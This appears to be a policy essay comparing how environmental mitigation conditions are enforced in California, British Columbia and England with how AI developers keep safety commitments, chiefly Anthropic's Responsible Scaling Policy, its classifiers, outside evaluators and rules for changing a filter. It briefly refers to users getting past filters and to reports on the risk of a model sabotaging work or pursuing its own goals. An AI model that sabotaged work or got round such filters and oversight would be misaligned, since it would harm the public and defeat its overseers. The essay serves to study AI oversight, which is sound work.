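In 2011, when San Diego County updated the general plan that guides its development, it left its climate measures to be worked out later but set fairly clear standards for them. It promised to prepare a climate plan within six months. By 2020 the plan was to cut emissions from the county's own operations by 17% from 2006 levels, and emissions from the wider community by 9%, through "comprehensive and enforceable" reductions. Relying partly on this promise, the county found that it had avoided or substantially lessened the general plan's effects on the climate.

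The climate plan the county adopted in June 2012 was much weaker. The county described the measures as recommendations and wrote that the plan "does not ensure reductions". It had not funded some of the main programs, including the replacement of its own vehicles, and set no detailed deadlines. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued the county.

In *Sierra Club v. County of San Diego* (2014), the California Court of Appeal held that the plan did not meet the commitment. The county had calculated that its measures would cut emissions by 19%, but the judges said that calculating a measure's effect was different from carrying it out. They wanted evidence that people would take part in the programs and that the county would pay for them.

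The county also argued that the Sierra Club had sued too late, because the deadline for challenging the 2011 review had passed. The court disagreed because the group was trying to enforce the 2011 promise rather than attack it.

Even after the ruling, San Diego County reached its 2020 deadline without a climate plan that had survived review in court. The county adopted another plan in 2018, but in June 2020 the Court of Appeal upheld a judgment setting it aside, according to CEQA Developments' *Third Time Is Not the Charm* (2020). The main problem this time was a measure that let developers offset emissions with carbon credits but lacked adequate standards for those credits. In 2021 the court found the same defects, including a lack of enforceable performance standards, in the measures for two housing developments, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Sierra Club v. County of San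 Diego* entry.

### How an agency can drop a measure

Under CEQA, an agency can sometimes delete mitigation measures it has already adopted. In 1986 Napa County adopted a plan for industrial development around its airport, with several mitigation measures. When it updated the plan in 1998, it deleted some measures it considered infeasible. Citizens' groups and a neighboring city challenged the update in *Napa Citizens for Honest Government v. Napa County Board of Supervisors* (2001). The Court of Appeal found the update invalid but rejected the idea that an agency could never delete a measure. The court reasoned that a county's needs change with nearby development, new laws and natural disasters (Abbott and Yamachika 2002).

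The court did make deleting a mitigation measure harder to justify than an ordinary planning decision. It presumed that the agency had adopted the measure after proper investigation. An agency that wants to drop the measure must therefore state a legitimate reason, support it with substantial evidence, and show that the measure is infeasible. Under CEQA, a measure is feasible if it can be carried out successfully within a reasonable time, given economic, environmental, social and technological factors. The agency must also consider the deletion when it judges whether the project's benefits still outweigh its harm.

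*Napa Citizens* concerned a land use plan and did not settle the procedure. In the 2005 Lincoln Place case, the court applied the test to all projects under CEQA and required the agency to explain the change in a supplemental EIR. A supplemental EIR requires the same kind of public notice and opportunity to comment as a draft of the original report. AIMCO could have asked the city to start this process if the relocation conditions had become unworkable, but the court found no evidence that it did so.

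*Katzeff v. Department of Forestry and Fire Protection* (2010) also applied the test to "ministerial" permits, which officials must issue if the application meets fixed requirements and which normally need no review under CEQA. The case concerned trees that earlier logging plans had protected as mitigation. The Court of Appeal held that an agency may not authorize the destruction of mitigation, even through a ministerial permit, without reviewing whether the mitigation is still needed, giving a reason and supporting that reason with substantial evidence.

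An agency also cannot drop a measure by reinterpreting it. San Diego County argued that its supervisors had made an "implied finding" that the climate plan met the 2011 commitment, and that judges should defer to that finding. The court required an express finding and rejected a reading that contradicted the measure's plain terms.

If these rules applied to the cyber filter, a developer could still loosen it to reduce false alarms. It would have to publish its reason, give figures for the harmless requests the filter was blocking, and show that it could not feasibly fix the problem while keeping the protection. But a full supplemental review would be too slow for routine changes and urgent repairs. A condition based on a performance standard would avoid much of this delay, because the developer would need permission only to lower the standard.

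### Cost, delay and weak checking

Lawyers who advise on development have complained that measures are hard to remove. Garrett, Brunton and colleagues, writing about the San Diego ruling, pointed to CEQA's "impediments" to deleting a measure from an earlier report. These rules can discourage agencies from experimenting, since a measure that seemed sensible at approval may be hard to drop later. The reply is that the agency approved the project partly because of the measure, so the developer should not keep the approval after abandoning the measure.

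A broader complaint is that a lawsuit can delay a project for years even if it fails, so opponents can use an environmental claim to bargain for something else. After the *Federation* case, the city's lawyer told CP&DR, a California planning publication, that the suit was only delaying transportation improvements. She regarded the growth framework itself as mitigation. Developers also face a long period of risk, because the usual short deadlines for challenging an approval do not apply to suits to enforce its conditions.

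Lincoln Place gives some support to both sides. The redevelopment was still in court sixteen years after it was first proposed. But seven of those years went to litigation over whether the project would illegally remove affordable housing, and the 2005 case arose because the owner had skipped conditions. Meeting them by taking photographs and offering the buildings for sale for 30 days would have taken far less time than the lawsuit. The tenants also had no other effective way to enforce the conditions, since the city was defending the owner's position.

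That dependence on lawsuits is a weakness of the California system, because the local government responsible for checking the mitigation also approved the project and may want it to succeed. The Los Angeles and San Diego cases show that an agency can adopt a detailed monitoring program and then neglect it. Court cases overrepresent failures, however, so these two are not evidence of how often monitoring works elsewhere.

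California's *Senate Bill No. 787* (2013) would have restricted certain CEQA suits against projects that complied with other environmental laws and local plans. To qualify, the agency or the developer would have had to publish an annual report on compliance with the monitoring program in an accessible electronic format. A 2015 bill contained a similar proposal, but neither became law. The proposals would have made breaches easier to see but removed some of the means of challenging a poor review.

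In June 2025 California instead exempted many projects from CEQA through two new laws, AB 130 and SB 131. The exemptions cover much housing in built-up areas, along with facilities such as rural health clinics and day care centers. An exempt project needs no EIR and therefore no monitoring program under section 21081.6. For some risks, the legislature wrote fixed requirements into AB 130 itself, such as an assessment of hazardous contamination on the site. AB 130 also now lets developers whose projects still need mitigation for the extra driving they cause pay into a state fund that supports affordable housing near public transportation. A payment is easier to verify than a promise that residents will drive less, but the agency then depends on the fund to produce the reduction in driving.

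## Enforcing conditions on the ground: a Canadian pipeline and English housing

The tenants of Lincoln Place had to sue before anyone enforced the conditions that protected them. In British Columbia, by contrast, a provincial office sends inspectors to check that large projects meet their conditions. They inspected the Coastal GasLink pipeline nearly 100 times and kept finding the same kind of breach for years. English councils also put binding conditions on new housing, but hardly anyone had checked whether finished estates met them until researchers surveyed 42 estates for a report published in December 2024.

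### The pipeline's certificate

The Coastal GasLink pipeline runs about 670 km across northern British Columbia, from near Dawson Creek to a gas export terminal at Kitimat. Under the province's Environmental Assessment Act, such a project needs an environmental assessment certificate, which ministers decide whether to issue after a review by the Environmental Assessment Office. They approved the pipeline in October 2014 with 32 legally enforceable conditions. According to the B.C. government (2014), the ministers were confident that, with these conditions, the project was unlikely to do significant harm, except to caribou and through greenhouse gas emissions.

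The conditions bind the company for the life of the project. Most of the later trouble involved Condition 26, which requires the company to carry out an environmental management plan that includes keeping loose soil out of streams and wetlands. Clearing a pipeline route strips the plants and topsoil from long slopes, so rain and melting snow can wash soil into the water below and damage fish habitat. The usual precautions are fairly simple, such as ridges and ditches that steer water off the slope, matting on bare ground, and barriers that catch sediment.

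By 31 January of each year during construction, Coastal GasLink had to send the office a compliance report for the previous year. Its *Environmental Assessment Certificate Year 4 Annual Compliance Report* (2022) contains a table in which the company assesses its own performance. The office also makes routine and spot inspections. When its officers find a breach, they can issue a warning, order the company to repair the damage or stop work, or recommend an administrative penalty, which is a fine the office imposes without going to court.

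Canada's federal government uses a similar instrument under the Impact Assessment Act of 2019. When it approves a project, the environment minister issues a decision statement containing conditions, and a company that breaks them commits an offense. The conditions must cover the mitigation measures the assessment relied on and a follow-up program to test whether those measures work. The minister may change a condition later, but only if this would not worsen the project's assessed effects. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could replace its cyber filter with a better one but not a weaker one. Some projects need both federal and provincial approval. In September 2026 the federal government approved the expansion of a liquefied natural gas plant at Tilbury, near Vancouver, and the province's certificate for it has 18 conditions, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Feds approve FortisBC's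 Tilbury LNG expansion under 'one project, one review'* (2026).

### Inspections, orders and penalties

By December 2020 the B.C. Environmental Assessment Office had ordered Coastal GasLink to take measures against erosion and hire an independent auditor. Inspectors returned in February 2022 and found the company in breach of both its management plan and the 2020 order, so the office issued a new order on 19 February (B.C. Environmental Assessment Office, 2022). In early April inspectors found the company in breach of both again, and the office issued another order on 14 April.

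The office had begun to impose penalties that February. The B.C. government (2024) listed them, in Canadian dollars, when it announced the last group:

| Date | Amount | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | $72,500 | Inadequate control of erosion and sediment |
| May 2022 | $170,100 | Breaches of conditions and orders on erosion, found in several inspections |
| January 2023 | $213,600 | Erosion control deficiencies found in February 2022 |
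| 19 September 2023 | $340,000 | Deficiencies found in four multi-day inspections in April and May 2022 |
| 19 September 2023 | $6,000 | False and misleading information, given in October 2022, about maintenance inspection records |
| 11 September 2024 | $590,000 (ten penalties) | Deficiencies found in April and May 2023 |

These amounts add up to $1,392,200. By September 2024 the office had also issued 59 warnings and 30 orders, 13 of which stopped work.

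The penalties came slowly. The B.C. government (2023) announced the January 2023 penalty eleven months after the inspections that led to it. It announced the $340,000 penalty about sixteen months after the inspections. By then another spring had passed, and the company had already committed the breaches that led to the ten penalties of 2024. The Narwhal, a Canadian environmental news outlet, reported that melting snow had flooded construction sites that spring and sent plumes of sediment into wetlands and waterways on the territory of the Wet'suwet'en, an Indigenous people. A penalty announced after a thaw can hardly change how the company prepared for it. AI developers release new models so often that a penalty on the same timetable might concern a model they had already replaced.

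### The compliance agreement

In July 2022 the province tried a different approach, and its environment minister signed a compliance agreement with Coastal GasLink, the first under a power in the 2018 Environmental Assessment Act. The agreement covered about 100 km of the route where crews had not yet broken ground, according to the B.C. government (2022). Like a consent order, it set continuing duties that both sides had accepted. The certificate's conditions still applied along the whole route.

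Under the B.C. Environmental Assessment Office's *Compliance Agreement* (2022), the company had to stop clearing roots and topsoil in each area until it had an approved work plan. The plan had to list the streams and wetlands at risk, specify how crews would install each erosion measure, and say who would maintain and inspect the measures. A qualified professional had to design the measures. An independent reviewer, paid by the company, then had five days to comment, and the company could reject a comment if it gave a reason.

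The Environmental Assessment Office then had two business days to comment on the plan or ask for more time. If it did neither, the plan counted as approved. That protected the company from long delays, but a weak plan could pass because the staff were busy. An authority that reviewed every update to a cyber filter would face the same pressure. It could treat updates that tighten the filter as approved unless it responds, and require express approval for updates that loosen it.

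Changes to a work plan usually went through the same review. But if crews met unforeseen conditions on the site, the company could depart from the plan at once, provided it reasonably expected to do no more environmental harm than the plan would have. It had to tell the office and the independent reviewer as soon as practicable, and the office could decide afterward whether the departure was justified. The office could also ask for changes if it saw that an approved plan was not working. A developer that discovers a new attack on its model needs similar freedom, since it may have to change the filter that day.

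The company broke the agreement within three months. In early October 2022 officers checked work sites against the agreement, accompanied by the contractor's erosion lead and environmental staff from TC Energy, one of the pipeline's owners (B.C. Environmental Assessment Office, *Inspection Record*, 2022). On 14 October the B.C. Environmental Assessment Office (2022) ordered the company to build in those areas only under an approved plan and to stop installing measures not specified in the plans. Officers recorded breaches of that order in November and in April and May 2023. In one May inspection they found measures that did not match the plans at sites along nearly 15 km of the route.

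### Could the penalties deter?

The penalties come to roughly US$1 million, or about 0.01% of the pipeline's cost, which ENR, an engineering magazine, put at $11 billion (apparently in US dollars). The cost of erosion control is a more useful comparison, because a company deciding whether to cut corners would weigh the likely penalty against the money it could save.

Coastal GasLink (2024) said that more than 500 people were working on erosion and sediment at the height of construction in spring 2023. If each cost an assumed $500 a day, the work cost $250,000 a day, and the penalties for the entire project would have paid for less than six days of it. The penalties alone are unlikely to explain why the company spent so much. Stop-work orders probably mattered more, because they delay completion while the company still has to pay for idle crews and machinery.

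The B.C. Environmental Assessment Office's *Administrative Penalty Assessment Form* (2024) for one of the ten 2024 penalties helps explain why the amounts stayed low. The company had breached the October 2022 order, for which the maximum penalty was $100,000. Officers started at $65,000 for the seriousness of the breach, added $10,000 for the company's record and $10,000 for repetition, and subtracted $5,000 for its efforts to prevent another breach, for a total of $80,000. They rated the potential harm as medium, partly because the company's own specialists had found little or no fish habitat, or no harm, at seven sites, but a few lines later they rated the potential harm as high.

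The officers accepted that the company might have saved money by not fully following the plans, but they had no evidence of it and added nothing to the penalty for savings. They also did not multiply the penalty by the number of days, although the breach covered three. If a penalty leaves out both savings and duration, paying it may be cheaper than complying, even for a company that did not plan the breach. The office had no evidence that this breach was deliberate.

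A higher maximum does not guarantee higher penalties. The Canada Energy Regulator, which oversees pipelines under federal law, can impose up to $100,000 a day for each violation, with no limit on the total. During a storm in January 2024, the oil pipeline company Trans Mountain had too few environmental workers to handle the floodwater, and it sent all its crews to one site, where senior managers were due to visit. In October 2025 the regulator issued the company notices totalling $292,000 for breaching a condition of its certificate. Trans Mountain paid $196,000, the regulator's largest cumulative penalty of its kind, according to CFJC Today's *Trans Mountain pipeline pays $196K penalty for environmental lapses after 2024 storm* (2025).

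Much larger penalties may also fail to deter companies. British Columbia fined the coal company Teck a record $16 million in 2023 for water pollution, a ruling now under appeal. It later added more than $3.6 million for delays in building treatment plants and for 171 breaches of water quality limits. In Castanet's *B.C. coal giant penalized millions for treatment delays, 171 pollution breaches*, a researcher at the conservation group Wildsight said the mines' former owners had made over $13 billion in profit over the same period and that the fines were too small to deter them.

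Coastal GasLink says in its defense that it has complied fully with the office's erosion requirements since autumn 2023. But it finished installing the pipe at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the company complied better or just had less digging to do. Nobody can observe how it would have behaved without inspections, either. The inspectors may have prevented a good deal of damage without ever getting the company to comply fully while it was building.

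### Planning conditions in England

In England, a developer usually needs planning permission from the local council, which can refuse a housing estate or approve it with conditions. These conditions might require the developer to plant a hedge, put up bird boxes or leave small gaps in garden fences for hedgehogs. National policy allows a condition only if it is necessary, relevant to planning and to the development, enforceable, precise, and reasonable in all other respects.

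A condition to "encourage wildlife" would fail the test of precision. A condition to "install 40 bird boxes at the places marked on the approved plan before anyone moves in" would probably pass, because an officer could visit the estate and count the boxes. It would be unreasonable to require birds to nest in every box, because the developer can't control whether they do. For the same reason, it would be unreasonable to require a cyber filter to stop every possible attack.

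A developer that wants to change or drop a condition can apply to the council, and appeal to the national government if the council refuses. If the developer ignores the condition, the council can serve a breach of condition notice under the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. The notice sets out what the recipient must do and allows at least 28 days to do it. The recipient has no right of appeal to the government, which makes this quicker than an ordinary enforcement notice. Anyone who fails to comply commits an offense, and a 2023 act removed the upper limit on the fine.

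The council can serve the notice on the company that built the estate or on whoever now controls the land. Once the builder has sold the houses, that can include homeowners who have never heard of the condition. The council normally loses its power to act ten years after the breach.

Councils also do not have to enforce. Under the act, a council "may" serve the notice, and under national policy enforcement is discretionary and should be proportionate. A council with few enforcement officers can reasonably decide to pursue an unsafe building before a missing hedge. Councils also have no general duty to visit finished estates, so their staff may approve a detailed planting plan and never find out whether anyone carried it out.

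### The "Lost Nature" survey

For *Lost Nature* (2024), Kiera Chapman, Malcolm Tait and Sarah Postlethwaite visited completed housing estates to see whether the ecological measures that developers had agreed with councils were there. Chapman and Tait are academics at Oxford and Sheffield, and Postlethwaite is a planning ecologist at Leicestershire County Council. The Royal Town Planning Institute (RTPI), the professional body for town planners, describes the work as the first check of ecological outcomes on so many housing estates.

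The survey covered 42 developments with nearly 6,000 houses, in five council areas. The researchers found only about half of the ecological features that should have been there, and only about a third when they excluded newly planted trees. The University of Sheffield's *New housing developments failing to protect wildlife* reports that 83% of the hedgehog gaps were missing, along with 75% of the bird and bat boxes and all of the insect boxes.

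Most of these features are cheap, and none needs new technology. A builder can cut a gap in a fence in minutes, so difficulty cannot explain much of the failure. More likely, nobody on the site was responsible for checking the list, or the builders did not expect the council to check it.

The survey covered 42 estates, a small part of England's new housing, in five council areas that may not represent the rest. Wild Justice, which commissioned and funded the research, had an interest in the result because it campaigns for stronger nature laws and brings legal cases. The researchers, however, were academics and a council ecologist. The survey's single percentage combines small items like bird boxes with more valuable ones like hedges. Residents may also have removed some of the missing boxes after builders put them up.

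The estates also predate Biodiversity Net Gain, a policy that took effect in 2024 and requires nearly all new housing developments in England to increase biodiversity. Wild Justice's *Lost Nature* (2025) argues that politicians use this policy to justify more building by saying that developers can mitigate the harm. Their justification depends on developers providing the habitat they promise.

### Missing, ineffective and unchecked measures

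Like the hedgehog gaps, some of Coastal GasLink's erosion controls were missing. The British Columbia Energy Regulator, which enforces separate pipeline laws, inspected part of the route in spring 2023. The company's records from the previous November said that crews had installed temporary controls on the slopes above one creek and expected to install permanent ones. The regulator's *Administrative Finding* (2026) concluded that crews had not installed the permanent controls before the slopes gave way and filled the creek channel with soil. An inspector with a list of required measures can find missing ones fairly easily.

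Other measures were in place but did not work. At a second stream, crews laid matting where they expected the water to flow, but they had not rebuilt the stream's channel. The water took another path and cut into bare ground beside the matting. An inspector who checked only for matting would have found it in place despite the erosion. Crews had also mixed snow into the soil they used to restore the route, so parts of it slumped when the weather warmed.

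The compliance agreement did little to catch this second kind of failure. The erosion plans had to target stated limits on how cloudy the water could be, but the agreement did not require the company to test whether the water met them. Inspectors could therefore confirm that every barrier matched the plan without knowing how much soil was reaching the stream. The American guidance on monitoring likewise distinguishes checking whether a measure exists from checking whether it works.

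The energy regulator's rules prohibited the company from letting harmful material enter a stream or making the soil unstable, regardless of what its plans said. The company pointed out that it had several erosion control plans and that the Environmental Assessment Office was already supervising it closely. The regulator replied that complying with the office's requirements would not guarantee compliance with its own. It also refused to reduce its penalty because of the office's earlier penalties, which the company said totaled $1,382,600.

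On 12 March 2026 the regulator fined the company $150,000. It could have imposed up to $500,000 for each provision broken, but it judged the harm moderate because the effects were temporary and there was no evidence of acute harm to fish. The decision came almost three years after the inspections, so a rule about results did not make enforcement faster.

The case also supports the American advice to measure conditions before a project begins. The company had classified the buried creek as fish-bearing before construction. Afterward, its consultants reclassified it as having no fish, partly because they could see no channel for about 50 meters downstream. The regulator noted that the consultants made these observations after the soil had filled the creek, and kept the original classification.

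A measure can also be missing or useless for years because nobody checks, so the number of recorded breaches is a poor guide to compliance. Coastal GasLink has a long public record of violations largely because officers inspected it so often. The English estates had a much shorter record, although half of their required features were missing. An AI developer with no known safeguard failures may have excellent safeguards, or it may never have let an outsider test them.

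Self-reporting only partly fills this gap. The company's November 2022 records helped the energy regulator by showing that crews still had permanent controls to install. But the Environmental Assessment Office found that the company had given false information about its maintenance inspections, and imposed a $6,000 penalty for it, the smallest of the project. False records can hide both missing and ineffective measures, so an authority that relies on a developer's reports has reason to punish a false report more heavily than an ordinary breach.

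## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the freedom to rewrite a promise

Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework it first published in September 2023, whereas Coastal GasLink could not rewrite its certificate when erosion control proved difficult. Anthropic issued five new versions of the RSP between February and July 2026. The policy was the first of its kind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

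### How a capability triggered a safeguard

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic made if-then commitments. If a model had a specified dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have specified safeguards in place. If the safeguards were not ready, it had to pause training or delay the release until they were. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

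If tests showed that a new model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to meet its ASL-3 standards for security and deployment. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of protection for deployment: limits on who gets which kind of access, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring for misuse, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the filters. Anthropic called this description non-binding, but it still had to meet the standard. If the classifiers were not good enough, Anthropic had to delay the model, even if a rival was about to release its own.

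Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had the dangerous capability, but it could no longer rule it out. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the security half of the standard. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the May 2025 revision excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters. Anthropic may well be right, but it did not need any outsider's agreement to make the change.

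Anthropic also checked its own compliance, and in 2024 it reported four small lapses, including a round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests to six months.

### What became of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional pledge. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally."

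| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | No training or release of a model that could cause catastrophic harm | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Required standards at capability thresholds | Company plans, with stricter recommendations for the industry |
| Main public documents | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
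| Who approves changes to the policy | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate research. In the first, it has such a model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, and it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

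In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. Any company already has that freedom, so the addition created no new duty.

Version 3.0 is firmer about existing safeguards. Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections against biological misuse, with classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. An outsider with access could test a classifier against that baseline. But the policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so it sets no similar baseline for the classifier Anthropic put on Fable 5 in July.

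### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and their reviewers

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments" and grades its own progress. It can change the goals, though it says it will try not to lower them simply because it cannot meet them.

One goal Anthropic set in February 2026 was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's bug bounty program, which rewards people for finding such flaws. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reported reaching the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. The goal was specific enough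 that Anthropic could have missed it, but the company made the comparison and judged the result itself.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the threats Anthropic considered, the evidence about its models' capabilities and behavior, the safeguards in use and how well they work, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must also discuss missed roadmap goals and notable departures from the safeguards in the previous report.

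For a filter, the most important rule covers what happens after a Risk Report is published. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with the report or to track noteworthy changes and report them, usually in the next Risk Report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. If Anthropic loosened a filter the day after publishing a report, the public might not find out for six months.

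The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of other developers, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

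Outside review is required only when a report covers models above the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has redacted so much of it that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their findings. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but it does not judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

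None of these reviewers can stop Anthropic from changing the policy. The board approves a new version after consulting the trust, and the company publishes it on or before the day it takes effect, with a record of the differences. A California agency that wants to drop a mitigation measure has to show that the measure is infeasible, whereas Anthropic only has to disclose the change.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the promise

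Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the rewrite, made the different argument that a hard trigger can distort the assessment it depends on. If finding that a model has a capability would halt the company's work, the people assessing the model are under pressure to conclude that it doesn't. A softer consequence lets them describe the risk more frankly. Karnofsky also noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had mentioned competitors who did not make similar commitments.

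Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, answered that people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he counted the commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic had abandoned. GovAI cautiously took the other side, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. In its view, whether the rewrite does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

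The critics have the stronger argument about assurance. A promise to pause is most valuable when competition makes pausing hard, and that is when Anthropic's promise is most likely to lapse. A conditional promise can still help if rivals can verify one another's safeguards, because each then has a reason to hold back as long as the others do. But Anthropic expects that it will often not know enough about its rivals to apply its own conditions, and its rivals have the same problem with Anthropic.

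OpenAI wrote a similar escape clause into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

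OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's rewrite because OpenAI's requirements apply until a rival acts, while Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has the right evidence about its rivals. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the clause's conditions. The clause also still lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's safeguards, whereas a pipeline company must keep its erosion controls even if a competitor neglects its own.

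### Would an outside authority make the findings more honest?

The threshold for automated AI research offers a partial test of Karnofsky's argument. If a model crossed it, the old policy required Anthropic to write a detailed case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and so did much of what the policy would have required, without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold.

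Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later. No public evidence shows that anyone distorted the finding on Opus 4.6, but it was a close judgment by people whose employer would have been worse off with the opposite finding.

Anthropic then revised the threshold twice, in April and July. In the July version, one way to cross it is for AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research. In the company's example, if tripling computing power and tripling the efficiency of methods normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate means two years' gains in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Progress that held steady only because AI offset a slowdown from other causes would not cross the threshold.

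METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's wider study estimated recent progress at roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

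METR published both on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that an earlier filing had warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, so it is unclear how much METR's review contributed.

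Karnofsky could point out that Anthropic made the admission once it no longer triggered an automatic halt. His critics could reply that the admission was easy because it had so few consequences. Under the July version, crossing the threshold can make outside review compulsory, but it delays development only if one of the two situations involving competitors also applies.

The effect of an outside authority would depend on who decides whether a model has a given capability. If the company decided and the authority only enforced the consequences, the company would be under more pressure to declare the capability absent, because declaring it present would trigger a legal halt as well as a self-imposed one. If the authority decided, the company would still control much of the evidence, so the authority would need the right to inspect that evidence and penalties for false information.

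It would also need a rule for uncertain cases. A range of 1.3 to 3 does not settle whether progress has doubled, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. An authority could make that presumption permanent, which would reduce the effect of a developer's incentive to read ambiguous evidence favorably. But the authority might have its own reasons to ignore violations, as the city of Los Angeles did at Lincoln Place, particularly if its government wanted domestic companies to stay ahead.

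Competition is a reason to apply the same duty to every developer, not to let each one decide for itself. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that the best way to implement its industry recommendations was probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments were adequate.

Companies may also promise less once their promises become enforceable. California requires Anthropic to follow a published framework, and Anthropic addresses this requirement in documents separate from the RSP. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than the RSP and contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, the law binds Anthropic to the less demanding document. Having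 an authority write the conditions would avoid this problem.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic made two further pledges, which mainly concern monitoring. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

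Anthropic began carrying out the first pledge on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish their findings without approval, and Anthropic may redact only certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive, without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish.

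These terms are better than those for METR's November study, a separate project that had begun earlier, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

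Embedded evaluators can also see problems that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still developing a model and using it internally, and that risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo had an interest in the outcome because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the argument also applies to a filter after release, because someone inside the company could notice a quiet change that an outside tester might take months to detect.

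Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that financial regulators place in large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish. Even if METR's contract gives it some right to continued access, the public and the government cannot enforce Amodei's pledge. The accord is also voluntary, and a company that ignored it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

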